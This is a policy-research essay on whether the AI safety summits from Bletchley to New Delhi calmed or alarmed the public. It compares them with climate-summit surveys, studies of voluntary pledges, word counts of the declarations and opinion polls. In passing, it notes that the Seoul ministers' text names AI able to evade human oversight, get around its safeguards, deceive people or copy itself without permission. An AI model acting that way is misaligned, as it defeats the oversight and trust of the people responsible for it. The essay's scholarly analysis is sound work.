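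It is hard to establish how much credit the summit deserves for raising the alarm, because OpenAI released ChatGPT a year before Bletchley. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) dates the sharp turn towards catastrophic risk from that release and attributes it partly to the influence of American technology companies. On that account, the summit reflected a change that had already happened. Even Chace says that ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 woke people up, and credits the summit only with disabling "the snooze button". It is therefore defensible to claim only that Bletchley made extreme risk a respectable subject for governments, when much of the public had already heard of it.

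Chace also wrote that there was "no going back". Fifteen months later, Campos and Touzet report, banners in the main hall of the Paris summit read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Britain's concern had survived a change of government. Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, quotes the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Worry about AI risk evidently kept some respectability in the country that hosted the first summit, but later hosts were free to ignore it.

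A conference about a technology's benefits can also draw attention to its dangers. Campos and Touzet point to the 1955 Geneva conference on nuclear energy, where governments shared technical knowledge about its civilian uses. They say it drew attention to nuclear safety and led to a permanent international forum in the middle of the Cold War. The comparison may be too favorable to the AI summits, because people already knew by 1955 that nuclear technology could destroy a city.

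Alarm doesn't always lead to restraint. A government that comes to believe AI will transform the world may decide it needs its own, and spend money on data centres rather than inspectors. Campos and Touzet list several huge investment programmes announced in early 2025 in America, China and Europe, and expect the race to increase the risks.

If summits mainly raise the alarm, people who hear about one should become more worried than similar people who do not, and politicians who had avoided the subject should start discussing it. Governments should also fund and staff work on extreme risks soon after a summit. The view would be weakened if worry and official attention had risen just as fast before Bletchley or in countries that took no part, or if they faded once the news coverage stopped. It would also fail if people who heard about a summit became calmer, although Edelman's work on symbols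 that alarm allows for a summit that frightens some people and soothes others.

### The suspicion that later summits do neither

A more sceptical group thinks these arguments fit the first two summits but not the later ones. France and India both ran their summits as trade events, above all to attract private money to domestic AI projects, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Summit Could Prove to Be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*. Campos and Touzet called Paris "a successful fundraiser". Alanoca and Okolo think governments in New Delhi continued the move they had made in Paris, away from safety and towards promoting their national AI companies.

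The investment figures fit this description. India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Indian conglomerate Reliance and its telecoms arm pledged $110 billion over seven years, and another conglomerate, Adani, pledged $100 billion by 2035, so only part of that money can arrive within the minister's two years. As with safety pledges, it is unclear how much the companies would have done anyway, and a host that needs a large total has little reason to ask.

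Publicity helps the companies as well as the host. According to the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact*, the presence of chief executives turned the summits into "frenzied media events", while the same executives ignored other international meetings on AI. Alanoca and Okolo report the journalist Karen Hao's complaint that industry was taking over the vocabulary of the debate. She thought Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported "regulation" only in a cosmetic form that favoured voluntary standards.

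Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, told Nolan that delegates in New Delhi had discussed the risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. Alanoca and Okolo noticed that people working on ethics and safety now regularly met at events outside the main programme. So a summit might help those people meet but do little to alarm or calm anyone else.

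There is some evidence against the sceptics. India's summit gave safety more room than France's had, according to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, although safety was now one subject among many. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about extreme risk, told Nolan it was "a good sign" that companies had made any commitments at all, and hoped these would lead to binding agreements. Chatham House said that every summit had "pushed the needle forward", but expected no meaningful international agreement from India's.

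If the sceptics are right, financial announcements should dominate the official results and the news, safety promises should get vaguer, and polls should barely change. A later summit could prove them wrong by producing a commitment that made a developer delay or change a model. Geneva offers an early test, and its programme will show whether the hosts have set aside time for companies to account for their Seoul promises.

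### Where the sides disagree

The critics, the defenders, those who value the alarm and the sceptics give different answers to three questions:

| | Did summits calm the public? | Did developers change their conduct? | Did pledges speed up or delay law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summits mainly reassure | Yes, more than the facts justified | No, or only where it was convenient | Delayed it, by removing pressure |
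| Summits constrain in stages | Possibly, and with growing justification | Yes, a little more after each round | Sped it up, by supplying a first draft |
| Summits raise the alarm | No, they made people more worried | Not because of the pledges, though perhaps later under public pressure | Pledges mattered little, but alarm sped it up |
| Later summits are investment events | Hardly, since the news was about money | No | Neither, because the hosts wanted investment more than law |

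The answer may differ by summit. It is possible that Bletchley raised the alarm, Seoul imposed a small constraint on developers, and Paris promoted data centres.

Defenders of the summits can accept a calmer public as long as it keeps asking for rules. They and the critics judge the companies' conduct by the same published frameworks, but disagree about whether the companies would have written them without the summits.

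The question about law is the hardest, because critics and defenders agree that pledges influence legislators but disagree about whether they help or hinder legislation. One way to tell is to see who quotes a pledge in debates over a bill. The pledge is helping if the bill's sponsors quote it as a standard that companies have already accepted and can hardly call impossible, and hindering, as Edelman would have expected, if the companies' lobbyists quote it as proof that no law is needed.

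## What climate summits and industry pledges did to public opinion

The United Nations has held climate conferences, known as COPs (Conferences of the Parties), since 1995, usually once a year. Like the AI summits, they bring governments together over a danger that most citizens can't measure for themselves. Newspapers in many countries write far more about climate change during the conferences. Social scientists have surveyed the public around several of them, sometimes returning to the same people afterwards.

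### Germany before and after the Paris summit

Brüggemann, De Silva-Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *The Appeasement Effect of a UN Climate Summit on the German Public*, surveyed 1,121 people three times: two weeks before the December 2015 Paris summit, during it, and four weeks after it. They chose Germany because a summit seemed likely to engage people there. The country borders France, its government was among the more ambitious on climate, and many of its journalists went to Paris.

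Most of these people came across news of the summit, mainly on television, but almost one in four noticed none in any of the media the researchers asked about. Nearly 70% did not discuss the summit, look anything up about it or comment online.

The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement or, in the last two rows, answered correctly.

| | Before | During | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
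| Climate change is an important problem | 67 | 67 | 65 |
| A global climate agreement is effective | 25 | 26 | 30 |
| Germany should play a leading role | 61 | 56 | 56 |
| Emerging countries are responsible for acting | 86 | 84 | 85 |
| I intend to act politically | 28 | 24 | 27 |
| I intend to choose climate-friendly food | 49 | 46 | 51 |
| Knew the summit's main aim | 28 | 36 | 36 |
| Knew that the world had not cut its emissions | 20 | 20 | 20 |

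Brüggemann and colleagues called this an "appeasement" effect, a term that overstates it. Germans worried about climate change almost exactly as much as before. They had a little more confidence in a global deal and were a little less keen for their own government to go first. This drop in demand for action still counts as reassurance, but it was very small. The average answer about German leadership fell from 3.7 to 3.6 on a scale from one to five.

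The researchers suggest that people were satisfied with the deal and concluded that they need not do more themselves. The timing supports only part of this explanation. Confidence in a global agreement rose mostly between the second and third surveys, as we would expect if the deal caused the rise. But support for German leadership had already dropped by the second survey, when delegates were still negotiating, and it fell no further after they reached the deal. Seeing so many governments work on the problem may have been enough to cause the drop. Some people may also have wanted other countries to share the effort, although they didn't hold emerging countries any more responsible than before.

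The question about leadership is also an imperfect measure of demand, because a German who thought somebody else should lead might still have wanted stricter limits on German power stations. The question about political action is closer to what a campaigner would care about. The share who intended to act politically fell by four points during the summit but had regained three a month later.

Some of the calm was probably justified, since governments had failed to reach a comparable agreement in Copenhagen six years earlier. But the Paris agreement relied on voluntary national pledges that governments had yet to carry out, and Brüggemann and colleagues found it worrying that citizens eased the pressure then.

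The study had no comparison group, because news of a summit can't be kept from half a country, so anything else in the news could have changed people's answers. For example, Germany was taking in hundreds of thousands of refugees that autumn, which might have made some voters less eager for their country to take the lead in anything. Asking people the same questions three times can also change their answers. The study covers only one country and one summit, which ended in success.

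### Why other surveys disagree

Unlike the German study, Bakaki and Bernauer's *Do Global Climate Summits Influence Public Awareness and Policy Preferences* had a comparison group. In late November 2014, shortly before a climate summit in Lima, the researchers surveyed 2,000 Americans about their awareness of climate change and the policies they favoured. During the summit, they sent randomly chosen participants short texts modelled on real news reports. One group read that the talks had made considerable progress and that many experts were optimistic, another read that the talks had made almost no progress, and a control group received nothing. Everyone then answered the original questions again. After the researchers removed people who dropped out, rushed or failed attention checks, 1,192 participants remained.

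Reading the optimistic text did not make people less willing to support costly measures, such as paying $30 more a month for energy. A drop in support would have suggested that good news from a summit calms people. The pessimistic text had no clear effect on these preferences either. Both texts raised awareness by about three points on a scale of 0 to 100, mostly among people who started with little. The awareness questions asked how much people had thought about global warming, how often they followed it in the news and whether they could explain it, so they measured attention and not whether anyone became more worried.

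This experiment is weaker evidence against the German finding than it seems. On the same 0 to 100 scale, support for German leadership fell by about two and a half points. Bakaki and Bernauer estimated that their texts moved policy preferences up by one point, with a margin of error of about four points either way, so they could easily have missed a fall as small as the German one. The participants they recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs were also more liberal than Americans in general, and some of the control group must have heard about Lima from the news.

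*Shifting public engagement* (Wonneberger, Meijers and Schuck, 2020) found that Dutch opinion on climate change shifted only a little overall around the Paris summit, but that the news affected some groups differently from others. The researchers surveyed 876 Dutch people two weeks before the summit and again in the week after it, and analysed 572 news items from the newspapers, television programmes and websites that Dutch people used most. They sorted respondents into five groups by their beliefs about climate change, involvement, policy preferences and intended actions. People with moderately positive or moderately negative views showed signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept news that fits one's opinions and resist news that doesn't.

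Britain hosted the Glasgow summit, COP26, from 31 October to 12 November 2021. Polls seem to contradict each other about what followed, partly because of when researchers asked their questions. The pollster Ipsos regularly asks Britons to name the most important issues facing the country. In November 2021 about four in ten mentioned the environment, a record, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Climate change must be treated as a systemic issue*. The New Statesman (2021) reported that climate change had become the public's top concern for the first time.

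Lampard, Graham and Jarvis (2024), in *Did Increased Media Coverage of Climate Change and the COVID19 Pandemic Affect...*, found no effect of the summit. They surveyed 6,082 British adults in four separate samples during 2021. In every survey, more than 80% were very or fairly concerned about climate change, and between 41% and 44% put climate and the environment among the country's three most important issues. The share who called it the single most important issue was 19% in October and 16% in December, a difference small enough to be chance.

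Both results can be correct, because Lampard and colleagues surveyed people in October and December and would have missed a rise that came and went in November. Ipsos recorded something like this. Four in ten people mentioned the environment as an issue in November, and only 13% chose it as the top issue in December, although the different measures mean the two figures aren't directly comparable.

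The two sets of questions also measure different things. People asked to name the most important issue have to rank their worries, and a new worry can push climate change down the list without making them less worried about it. Lampard and colleagues found an example in January and February 2021, when Britain was under strict Covid restrictions. Only 8% then called climate the single most important issue, the lowest share of the year, but 89% were concerned about it, the highest share of the year.

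Hope changed more clearly than concern did. Climate Outreach, a British charity that advises campaigners on how to talk about climate change, reviewed polls taken from a week before the Glasgow summit to a week after it. It found a small increase in optimism about the conference, which fits the German result, but young people did not become more optimistic. More people answered "don't know" as the summit went on, possibly because they were hearing contradictory accounts.

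News coverage may decide which way opinion moves. *Success or Failure?* (2024) compared Swedish news about the Glasgow summit with the beliefs of a panel surveyed twice, with interviews spread over successive days to track changes as they happened. Swedes formed a view of whether the summit had succeeded almost as soon as it ended. News framing mattered most when delegates settled the final agreement, and it still had small effects on people's general beliefs about climate change several weeks later.

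The Copenhagen summit of 2009 is the best-known failure, and Climate Outreach associates it with a significant fall in public concern. That fall is hard to explain if summits calm people by appearing to succeed, because an obvious failure should then alarm them. People may instead have decided that the problem was hopeless and stopped thinking about it. Edelman described people who fell silent because they were satisfied, but a poll that measured only concern could not distinguish satisfaction from hopelessness.

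The economy may also have reduced concern about climate change. Peisker, Hoffmann and Muttarak (2026), in *Climate news mediates extreme weather effects on climate change concern*, describe European concern falling until 2012 in the aftermath of the global recession. Bakaki and Bernauer reviewed earlier research and considered the evidence on whether downturns reduce concern ambiguous. Because the summit failed in the middle of the slump, a fall in the polls isn't enough to tell which of them caused it.

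These surveys give little support to the idea that summits make people worry less. There is better evidence that summits slightly raise confidence that governments are making progress. One study suggests that people then ask slightly less of their own government, but it was the only one that included a direct question about national leadership, so the others can't confirm or refute that finding.

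### What summit news is about

People can learn about a danger from a summit only if the news coverage describes it. In *Climate summits and protests have a strong impact*, Lochner, Stechemesser and Wenz (2024) searched about nine million articles published by nine German newspapers between 1990 and 2021, and found more than 90,000 about climate change. Climate articles made up 1.56% of coverage on average. In the week a UN climate summit opened, their share rose by 0.8 percentage points, or about half. The rise lasted around five weeks, longer than for any other event they studied.

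They then divided the number of extra articles about climate change by the number of extra articles about the event. A ratio above one means that an event led journalists to write about climate change even in articles that did not mention the event.

| Event | Rise in climate articles that week, in percentage points | Extra climate articles for each extra article about the event |
|---|---|---|
| UN climate summit | 0.80 | 1.03 |
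| Report by the UN's climate science panel | 0.61 | 1.31 |
| Climate protest | 0.17 | 3.34 |
| German heat wave | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| G7 or G8 summit | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Climate summits therefore produce a great deal of news about the summits themselves and hardly any other news about climate change. Protests attract far less attention, but journalists who cover them tend to write about the subject of the protest as well. The ratio is low for G7 meetings because climate is only one of several things that leaders discuss there. The study counted articles and didn't examine their tone, as Lochner acknowledged in *Protests spark media attention about climate change*, so an article ridiculing a summit counted as much as one praising it.

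In *Media Representation of Climate Change*, Belić, Balabanić and Đuho Vulin (2026) examined 151 articles on the 2023 Dubai climate summit from eight international news sites and one Croatian newspaper. Of these, 40% dealt with the global context, 23% with the politics of the event and only 15% with the state of the climate. The rest were local stories or examples of good practice. "Global context" is a loose category that could include a good deal about danger, and the people who sorted the articles agreed least often about their themes. Coverage also varied widely by outlet. The politics of the event was the theme of 35% of the sampled articles in the Washington Post, compared with 9% on the BBC's international site.

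Journalists usually judge a climate summit as a success or a failure, according to *Success or Failure?*, and the verdict readers get can depend on the medium. After Glasgow, the large newspapers that Climate Outreach studied in Britain, Germany and South Africa mostly described limited progress, while most of the influential voices on social media called the summit a failure. *Divergences between mainstream and social media discourses* reports the same split between leading English-language newspapers in Australia, India, Britain and the United States and prominent Facebook and Instagram accounts. One of its researchers, Sanford, worries that such fragmentation could hinder public support for climate policy, according to CMCC's *How mainstream and social media influence public perceptions of climate negotiations*. Fragmentation could also protect people from false comfort. Young people are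 probably the most likely to get their news from social media, and they were the group whose optimism did not rise.

None of this attention lasts. In the New Statesman's count of British climate coverage, each surge around a major summit gave way to a decline. Sky News started a daily climate show in April 2021, in the build-up to Glasgow, and downgraded it after 12 months. In *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?* (2022), the geographer Mike Hulme links the decision to the economist Anthony Downs's 1972 theory of the "issue-attention cycle", in which the media and the public soon tire of even important problems. He adds that the cost of living and the war in Ukraine may have seemed more pressing to Sky's viewers.

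While it lasts, climate coverage seems to increase public concern, if it has any effect. Peisker and colleagues combined surveys from 22 European countries between 2014 and 2019 with 1.2 million articles from online news sites. When national outlets published more climate news, a slightly larger share of people named climate change as one of the two most important issues facing the European Union. Regional outlets had no such effect, and national news seemed to matter only once there was a lot of it. The study controlled separately for the summits themselves, so its estimate describes climate news in general. A summit might still reassure people by appearing to achieve something, even as the volume of news leads more of them to think the subject important.

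### Whether voluntary pledges weaken support for law

Experimenters have used environmental policy to test the critics' more specific claim, that voluntary promises by companies weaken the demand for compulsory rules.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, government officials, and activists reached with the help of the conservation group Audubon. The researchers told them about programmes in which companies voluntarily limit some environmental harm, and examined whether participants still wanted the government to impose much stricter rules. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation.

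The response of activists and officials is surprising, because Edelman's theory suggests that environmental campaigners would see through a weak programme sooner than most people. They also have more influence than the average voter over whether a bill becomes law, because activists organise the pressure and officials decide how to respond.

The effect depended on how many companies took part. In a working paper with the same title, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported that it appeared only when nearly all the companies in an industry joined. In the published article a year later, they wrote more cautiously that it was strongest when all of them did. Either way, a company acting alone should expect little political benefit, which gives an industry a reason to recruit the companies that have not joined. In an article for Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2019), Malhotra explained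 that companies may go beyond what the law requires to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that the problem is being dealt with and that expensive regulation is unnecessary.

Other experiments point the opposite way. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, legal scholars report two studies on whether people become more or less willing to support a law after companies announce that they have changed their practices. People might think the problem is solved, or they might notice it for the first time. The scholars found that announcements can increase support for legislation, though the effect varied with people's political views.

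The two sets of results may differ because they concern different laws. In the studies where support rose, the proposed law required the practice that companies had already announced. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, the proposed rules went well beyond what companies had volunteered to do. A pledge may therefore make it easier to pass a law that requires the same thing, since companies have shown they can do it, but harder to pass a stricter one, since the problem now seems smaller. No experiment compared the two kinds of law side by side, so this is an inference.

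Weaker support for a law isn't always a loss, because if companies keep a genuine promise, the public may get much of the benefit without the expense of making and enforcing rules. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents an economic model of activists, companies and a regulator in which self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. A delay of several years may be acceptable for a slow-moving danger, but developers release new AI models every few months, so the same delay would cover many generations of the technology.

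### What carries over to AI

The climate findings suggest that an AI summit should get a burst of coverage, mostly about the summit itself, and that public attention should return to normal within weeks. They also suggest that researchers looking for reassurance should ask people whether governments are coping and whether their own government should do more. A survey a month or two after the summit could miss a brief change, as the British surveys may have missed a November peak.

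The Bletchley AI summit had at most 100 participants, whereas more than 30,000 people took part in the Paris climate summit and more than 4,000 journalists attended the one in Dubai. If an event as large as the Paris summit moved German opinion by only five points, a small AI summit probably moved opinion in most countries by less than a poll can detect.

Opinions about AI may be easier to change, however. Brüggemann and colleagues thought that Germans had settled their basic views on climate change before the Paris summit. In the American experiment, the news had the most effect on people who started with little awareness. Extreme risks from AI had become a prominent subject only about a year before governments met at Bletchley. That first AI summit could therefore have changed public opinion more than Paris, the twenty-first climate conference, did in Germany, but it could have alarmed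 people as easily as it reassured them.

The later AI summits have broader agendas, which makes them more like G7 meetings than climate conferences. German coverage of G7 meetings usually left out climate, and coverage of these AI summits might similarly report on investment without mentioning the dangers of AI.

The experiments on pledges carry over better, because frontier AI meets their main condition more easily than most industries do. There are few enough frontier developers for a summit host to get nearly all of them to sign the same pledge, and the leading American ones signed in Seoul. If the environmental results hold for AI, those signatures made it easier for legislators to require companies to publish safety frameworks, but harder to require outside testing or make companies stop at limits set by others.

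The participants in these experiments knew about the pledges because the researchers told them. Most voters have probably never heard of the Seoul commitments, so any loss of pressure would come mainly from the campaigners, officials and legislators who have.

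## What the AI summits said, and how publics responded

Most people who hear about an AI summit hear only a phrase or two of what governments agreed, chosen by a journalist. Critics say that over four summits these phrases shifted from talk of danger to process language about dialogue, cooperation, frameworks and next meetings. The declarations are short and public, so anyone can test that claim. Finding out how the phrases affected public opinion is much harder.

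### Four summits, five texts

The UK government has published the Bletchley Declaration, the Australian government the Seoul texts, the Prime Minister of Canada the Paris statement and India's Ministry of External Affairs the New Delhi Declaration. Leaders signed one of the two main Seoul texts on the first day, and ministers signed the other on the second. The two differ enough to need separate rows.

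The counts below cover only the running text, without titles, headings, annexes, signatories or the name of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A danger word is any word that contains "risk" or "harm". A cooperation or growth word is any word that contains "cooperat", "collaborat", "dialogue", "inclusi", "innovat" or "growth". Every occurrence counts. A concrete duty is an undertaking by governments or companies that is specific enough for an outsider to check later whether they carried it out. Invitations to the next summit and projects that governments had already launched do not count.

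| Text | Worst danger named | Who is responsible | Concrete duties | Danger words | Cooperation and growth words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Developers, who have "a particularly strong responsibility" | 0 | 22 | 21 |
| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | Only "the broad range of risks from AI" | Organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI have a "particular responsibility" | 0 | 4 | 19 |
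| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | "severe risks", including AI able to "evade human oversight" | Developers, with governments promoting outside tests | 1 | 22 | 21 |
| Paris, February 2025 | "the risks of AI to information integrity" | The signatories, in general terms | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None, only "potential security aspects" | Nobody, though signatories recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" | 0 | 0 | 14 |

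Neither of the two concrete duties applies to developers. Ministers in Seoul planned to work with companies and researchers to define the point at which a model's risks become severe, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The Paris statement does not mention the subject. The Paris signatories recommitted to starting a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, which they had already promised in a UN agreement. The UN held the dialogue in Geneva in July 2026.

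The critics are right that danger language disappeared from the declarations, but process language did not displace it. The Bletchley text used almost as many cooperation and growth words as danger words. The number of cooperation and growth words had fallen by a third by New Delhi, though the New Delhi text is also considerably shorter. All five texts refer often to cooperation, but only the Bletchley text and the Seoul ministers' text describe what it was meant to prevent.

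The New Delhi signatories instead took note of a series of named projects, such as a charter for spreading access to AI and a playbook for training workers. They used the word "voluntary" ten times, compared with once in the Paris statement and never in the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Words for inclusion disappeared too, although the New Delhi text has a good deal about affordable access, a similar idea. Alanoca and Okolo think that sessions on solidarity and social impact were never central to any of the summits and have now been "fully sidelined".

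At Bletchley in 2023, governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi in 2026, they wrote in a similar sentence that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained "important".

Counting words is a crude measure. Two of the four danger words in the Seoul leaders' text come from the phrase "risk-based", which isn't alarming, and the rule leaves out words such as "misuse" and "disinformation". But a different count leads to the same conclusion. Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) gives 57 uses of "risk" for Bletchley, 26 for Seoul, one for Paris and none for New Delhi. The Bletchley Declaration contains only 18, so his figure probably includes other documents from the summit. He also records no use of "open" in New Delhi, although the text mentions open-source applications.

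### Why the danger disappeared

Seoul is the best evidence that summit texts don't have to be bland, even though every government has to accept every sentence. Ten countries and the EU agreed on the leaders' declaration, which contained four danger words. A day later, 27 countries and the EU agreed on a ministers' text that contained 22. The ministers were also more specific than governments had been at Bletchley. They named AI that could help people outside any government make chemical or biological weapons, and AI that could get around its safeguards, deceive people or copy itself without permission.

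Countries also spoke frankly about AI's risks with a rival power present. China joined the Bletchley Declaration, which names catastrophic harm. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, reports that China did not sign in Seoul but signed again in Paris.

Leaders had already stopped mentioning severe harm in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), when Joe Biden was still the American president and Britain was co-chairing the summit. American politics therefore can't explain how the change began. The declaration presented safety, innovation and inclusivity as three related goals, as the South Korean hosts had wanted.

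The host was again the main influence in Paris, where the French organisers chose to play down extreme risks. The new American administration reportedly refused any mention of existential risk, which may have removed any remaining chance of stronger wording. The signatories also limited the statement to civil uses of AI, as at the earlier summits, according to a note in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The same page lists non-state signatories, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, but none of the leading frontier developers.

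American influence is easier to see at the New Delhi summit. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the US endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. If India wanted an American signature, it therefore had a good reason to write "voluntary" often. India also had its own stated goal, which IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes as moving the global conversation toward "demonstrable impact", with an emphasis on inclusive growth. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to the text.

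The declaration's wording was settled before the summit. On 10 February 2026, six days before it opened, officials in Brussels circulated a revised draft to EU governments. That draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final text almost word for word, with blanks for the names of the endorsing countries. Anything researchers told ministers during the week in New Delhi came too late to affect the text.

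So the hosts' politics explain most of the shift, and they mattered so much because the summits are informally structured. A host that measures success by the number of signatures also has an incentive to leave out anything contentious. Observers disagree about whether the shift was good. The AI Now Institute thinks the original vision of a safety summit "has diluted over time". The trade and development site eTrade for all called Paris a success that brought clarity, and it welcomed the end of Bletchley's focus on risk.

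### What the press passed on

There seems to be no published study of how the press covered the AI summits. Researchers have measured how many weeks of attention each climate summit got in German newspapers, but nobody has done the same for Bletchley or its successors, or recorded which dangers the articles named and whom they quoted. Most of the available accounts come from people who had a stake in the coverage.

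AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the effects of algorithms, argues in *AI Safety Summit* that reporting on Bletchley in Britain and abroad largely repeated the organisers' emphasis on frontier risks. It says even critical articles accepted that the technology was unstoppable and did not ask what was missing from the conversation. Connected by Data, which had helped organise the open letter criticising the summit as closed, was happier with the press. Its *Data Policy Digest* (2023) welcomed the letter's appearance first in the Financial Times and then across much of the summit coverage. Both accounts can be true, because a journalist can report a prime minister's warning about extinction and add a paragraph about the letter.

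Sunak also interviewed Elon Musk on the last day of the summit. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, both the interview and the summit brought long-term risks to the forefront. The main thing viewers learned from Bletchley, if anything, was probably that important people were worried. That fits the view that summits raise alarm better than it fits the critics' view, though viewers also saw those people meeting to address the risks.

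Studies of AI news in general suggest that viewers may have heard mostly from companies. *Addressing AI Safety immediately*, a briefing that the foundation Luminate published on the first day of the Bletchley summit in 2023, cites research by Rootcause on 30,000 YouTube videos and 1,000 British and European articles from May 2023. Rootcause found that companies were by far the most quoted, that nobody from civil society was among the 20 most-quoted people or organisations, and that only two of the 20 most-quoted people were women. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, nearly 60% of British articles about AI in 2018 were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

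*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news coverage of AI dangers in 27 countries. Harms to society were the most common in every region with published figures, while existential threats made up a small share, peaking at 9% in Europe and the Middle East. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that outlets in six countries, including Britain, the United States and India, prioritized different risks, as did left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets. Governments at Bletchley therefore discussed a kind of danger that journalists rarely mention, and a summit that puts it on the front page for two days may be unusual news.

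Reports on the later summits were less flattering to the hosts. Agence France-Presse's article on New Delhi, carried by Daily Sabah, mentioned the lack of binding steps in its headline. The mainstream press described Paris as a diplomatic failure, which eTrade for all acknowledged but disputed. Edelman's theory requires the public to receive a comforting symbol, and a headline about missing obligations offers little comfort.

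It is also doubtful that many people remembered the summits, and a declaration can only reassure people it reaches. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), published by the British ministry responsible for AI, reports that 44% of people surveyed had come across news about the use of data in the previous six months. The survey took place in July and August 2024, about two months after the Seoul summit. More than half of that 44% could not recall what the story was about, and the others mostly named leaks and misuse of data. The question was about data and not AI, so respondents might not have thought of a summit.

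### Polls on either side of a summit

No poll isolates the effect of an AI summit. Nobody seems to have interviewed the same people before and after one, as researchers did in Germany around the Paris climate summit, or to have shown news from Bletchley to a random half of a sample. The available polling consists of a handful of questions repeated months or years apart, nearly all in the United States.

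The most useful poll question is one from YouGov about how much people worry that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned, though at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. YouGov (2023) asked again on 20 November, 18 days after the Bletchley summit. If the company listed the answers in its usual order, 43% were concerned. A year later, 36% were concerned in a survey with the same wording, according to *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* from MarketingProfs, a trade site for marketers.

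| Question | Before | After | Summits in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (US) | 46%, April 2023, 20,810 people | 43%, 20 November 2023, 1,989 people | Bletchley |
| The same question (US) | 43%, 20 November 2023, 1,989 people | 36%, 27 November to 3 December 2024, 1,110 people | Seoul |
| Feel "cautious" about advances in AI (US) | 53%, 27 November to 3 December 2024, 1,110 people | 54%, 31 March to 2 April 2026, 1,099 people | Paris and New Delhi |
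| AI's effect on society will be positive, or negative (UK) | 14% positive, 25% negative, August 2023, 4,225 people | 43% positive, 33% negative, July and August 2024, 4,947 people | Bletchley and Seoul |

The extinction question gives the critics only weak support. Worry about extinction fell by ten points over the 20 months in which governments held two safety summits. But the three-point fall around Bletchley is only slightly more than sampling error could produce, and the two polls were seven months apart. The larger fall came over the following year, when people were also getting used to chatbots and no catastrophe had happened. Few Americans are likely to have followed the summit in South Korea. The summits may have contributed something, but growing familiarity with AI explains the fall at least as well.

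The critics also predicted that people who know AI only from the news would be the calmest. In the same survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. This fits the prediction, but people who are already frightened may read more about AI, and those who claim to know a lot are not always right.

The British surveys taken three months before the Bletchley summit and eight months after it can't show whether the summit changed opinion, because their results aren't comparable. UKAuthority's *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI* reported that 58% expected a neutral effect, while its *DSIT tracker shows public increasingly positive about AI* put the share at 20%. Both optimists and pessimists became more numerous. Opinion rarely moves that far in a year, so the ministry had probably changed the answer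 options. The survey was otherwise the best placed to detect an effect of the summit, because it had large samples before and after and covered the country where a summit was most likely to be noticed.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) has the longest series. Pew asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. These are the percentages who were more concerned than excited.

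| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Worry rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group between 2022 and 2023. Pew did its 2022 survey in December, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its 2023 survey in the summer, so the rise came as chatbots became widely known and before any AI summit. Between 2023 and 2024, a period that included the Bletchley and Seoul summits, worry fell by one to three points in all four age groups. The fall could reflect a small calming effect from the summits or the public's recovery from a shock, and in any single age group a change of that size could be chance.

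Since 2024, worry about AI has risen by 16 points among people under 30 and fallen by nine among those aged 50 to 64. The summits are an unlikely cause, since they would have had to alarm younger people while reassuring older ones. Concern about jobs is a more likely cause. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 March, six weeks after the New Delhi summit, found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, with the youngest adults the most pessimistic. More people were using AI than before, and more thought it would do harm in their daily lives. The summit was meant to celebrate the benefits of AI, but it had evidently not persuaded them.

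YouGov (2026) ran its survey at almost the same time and found that 54% of Americans were cautious about advances in AI and 47% were concerned. The share who were cautious was nearly the same as in late 2024, before governments met in Paris and New Delhi.

### Trust, regulation and the autumn of 2026

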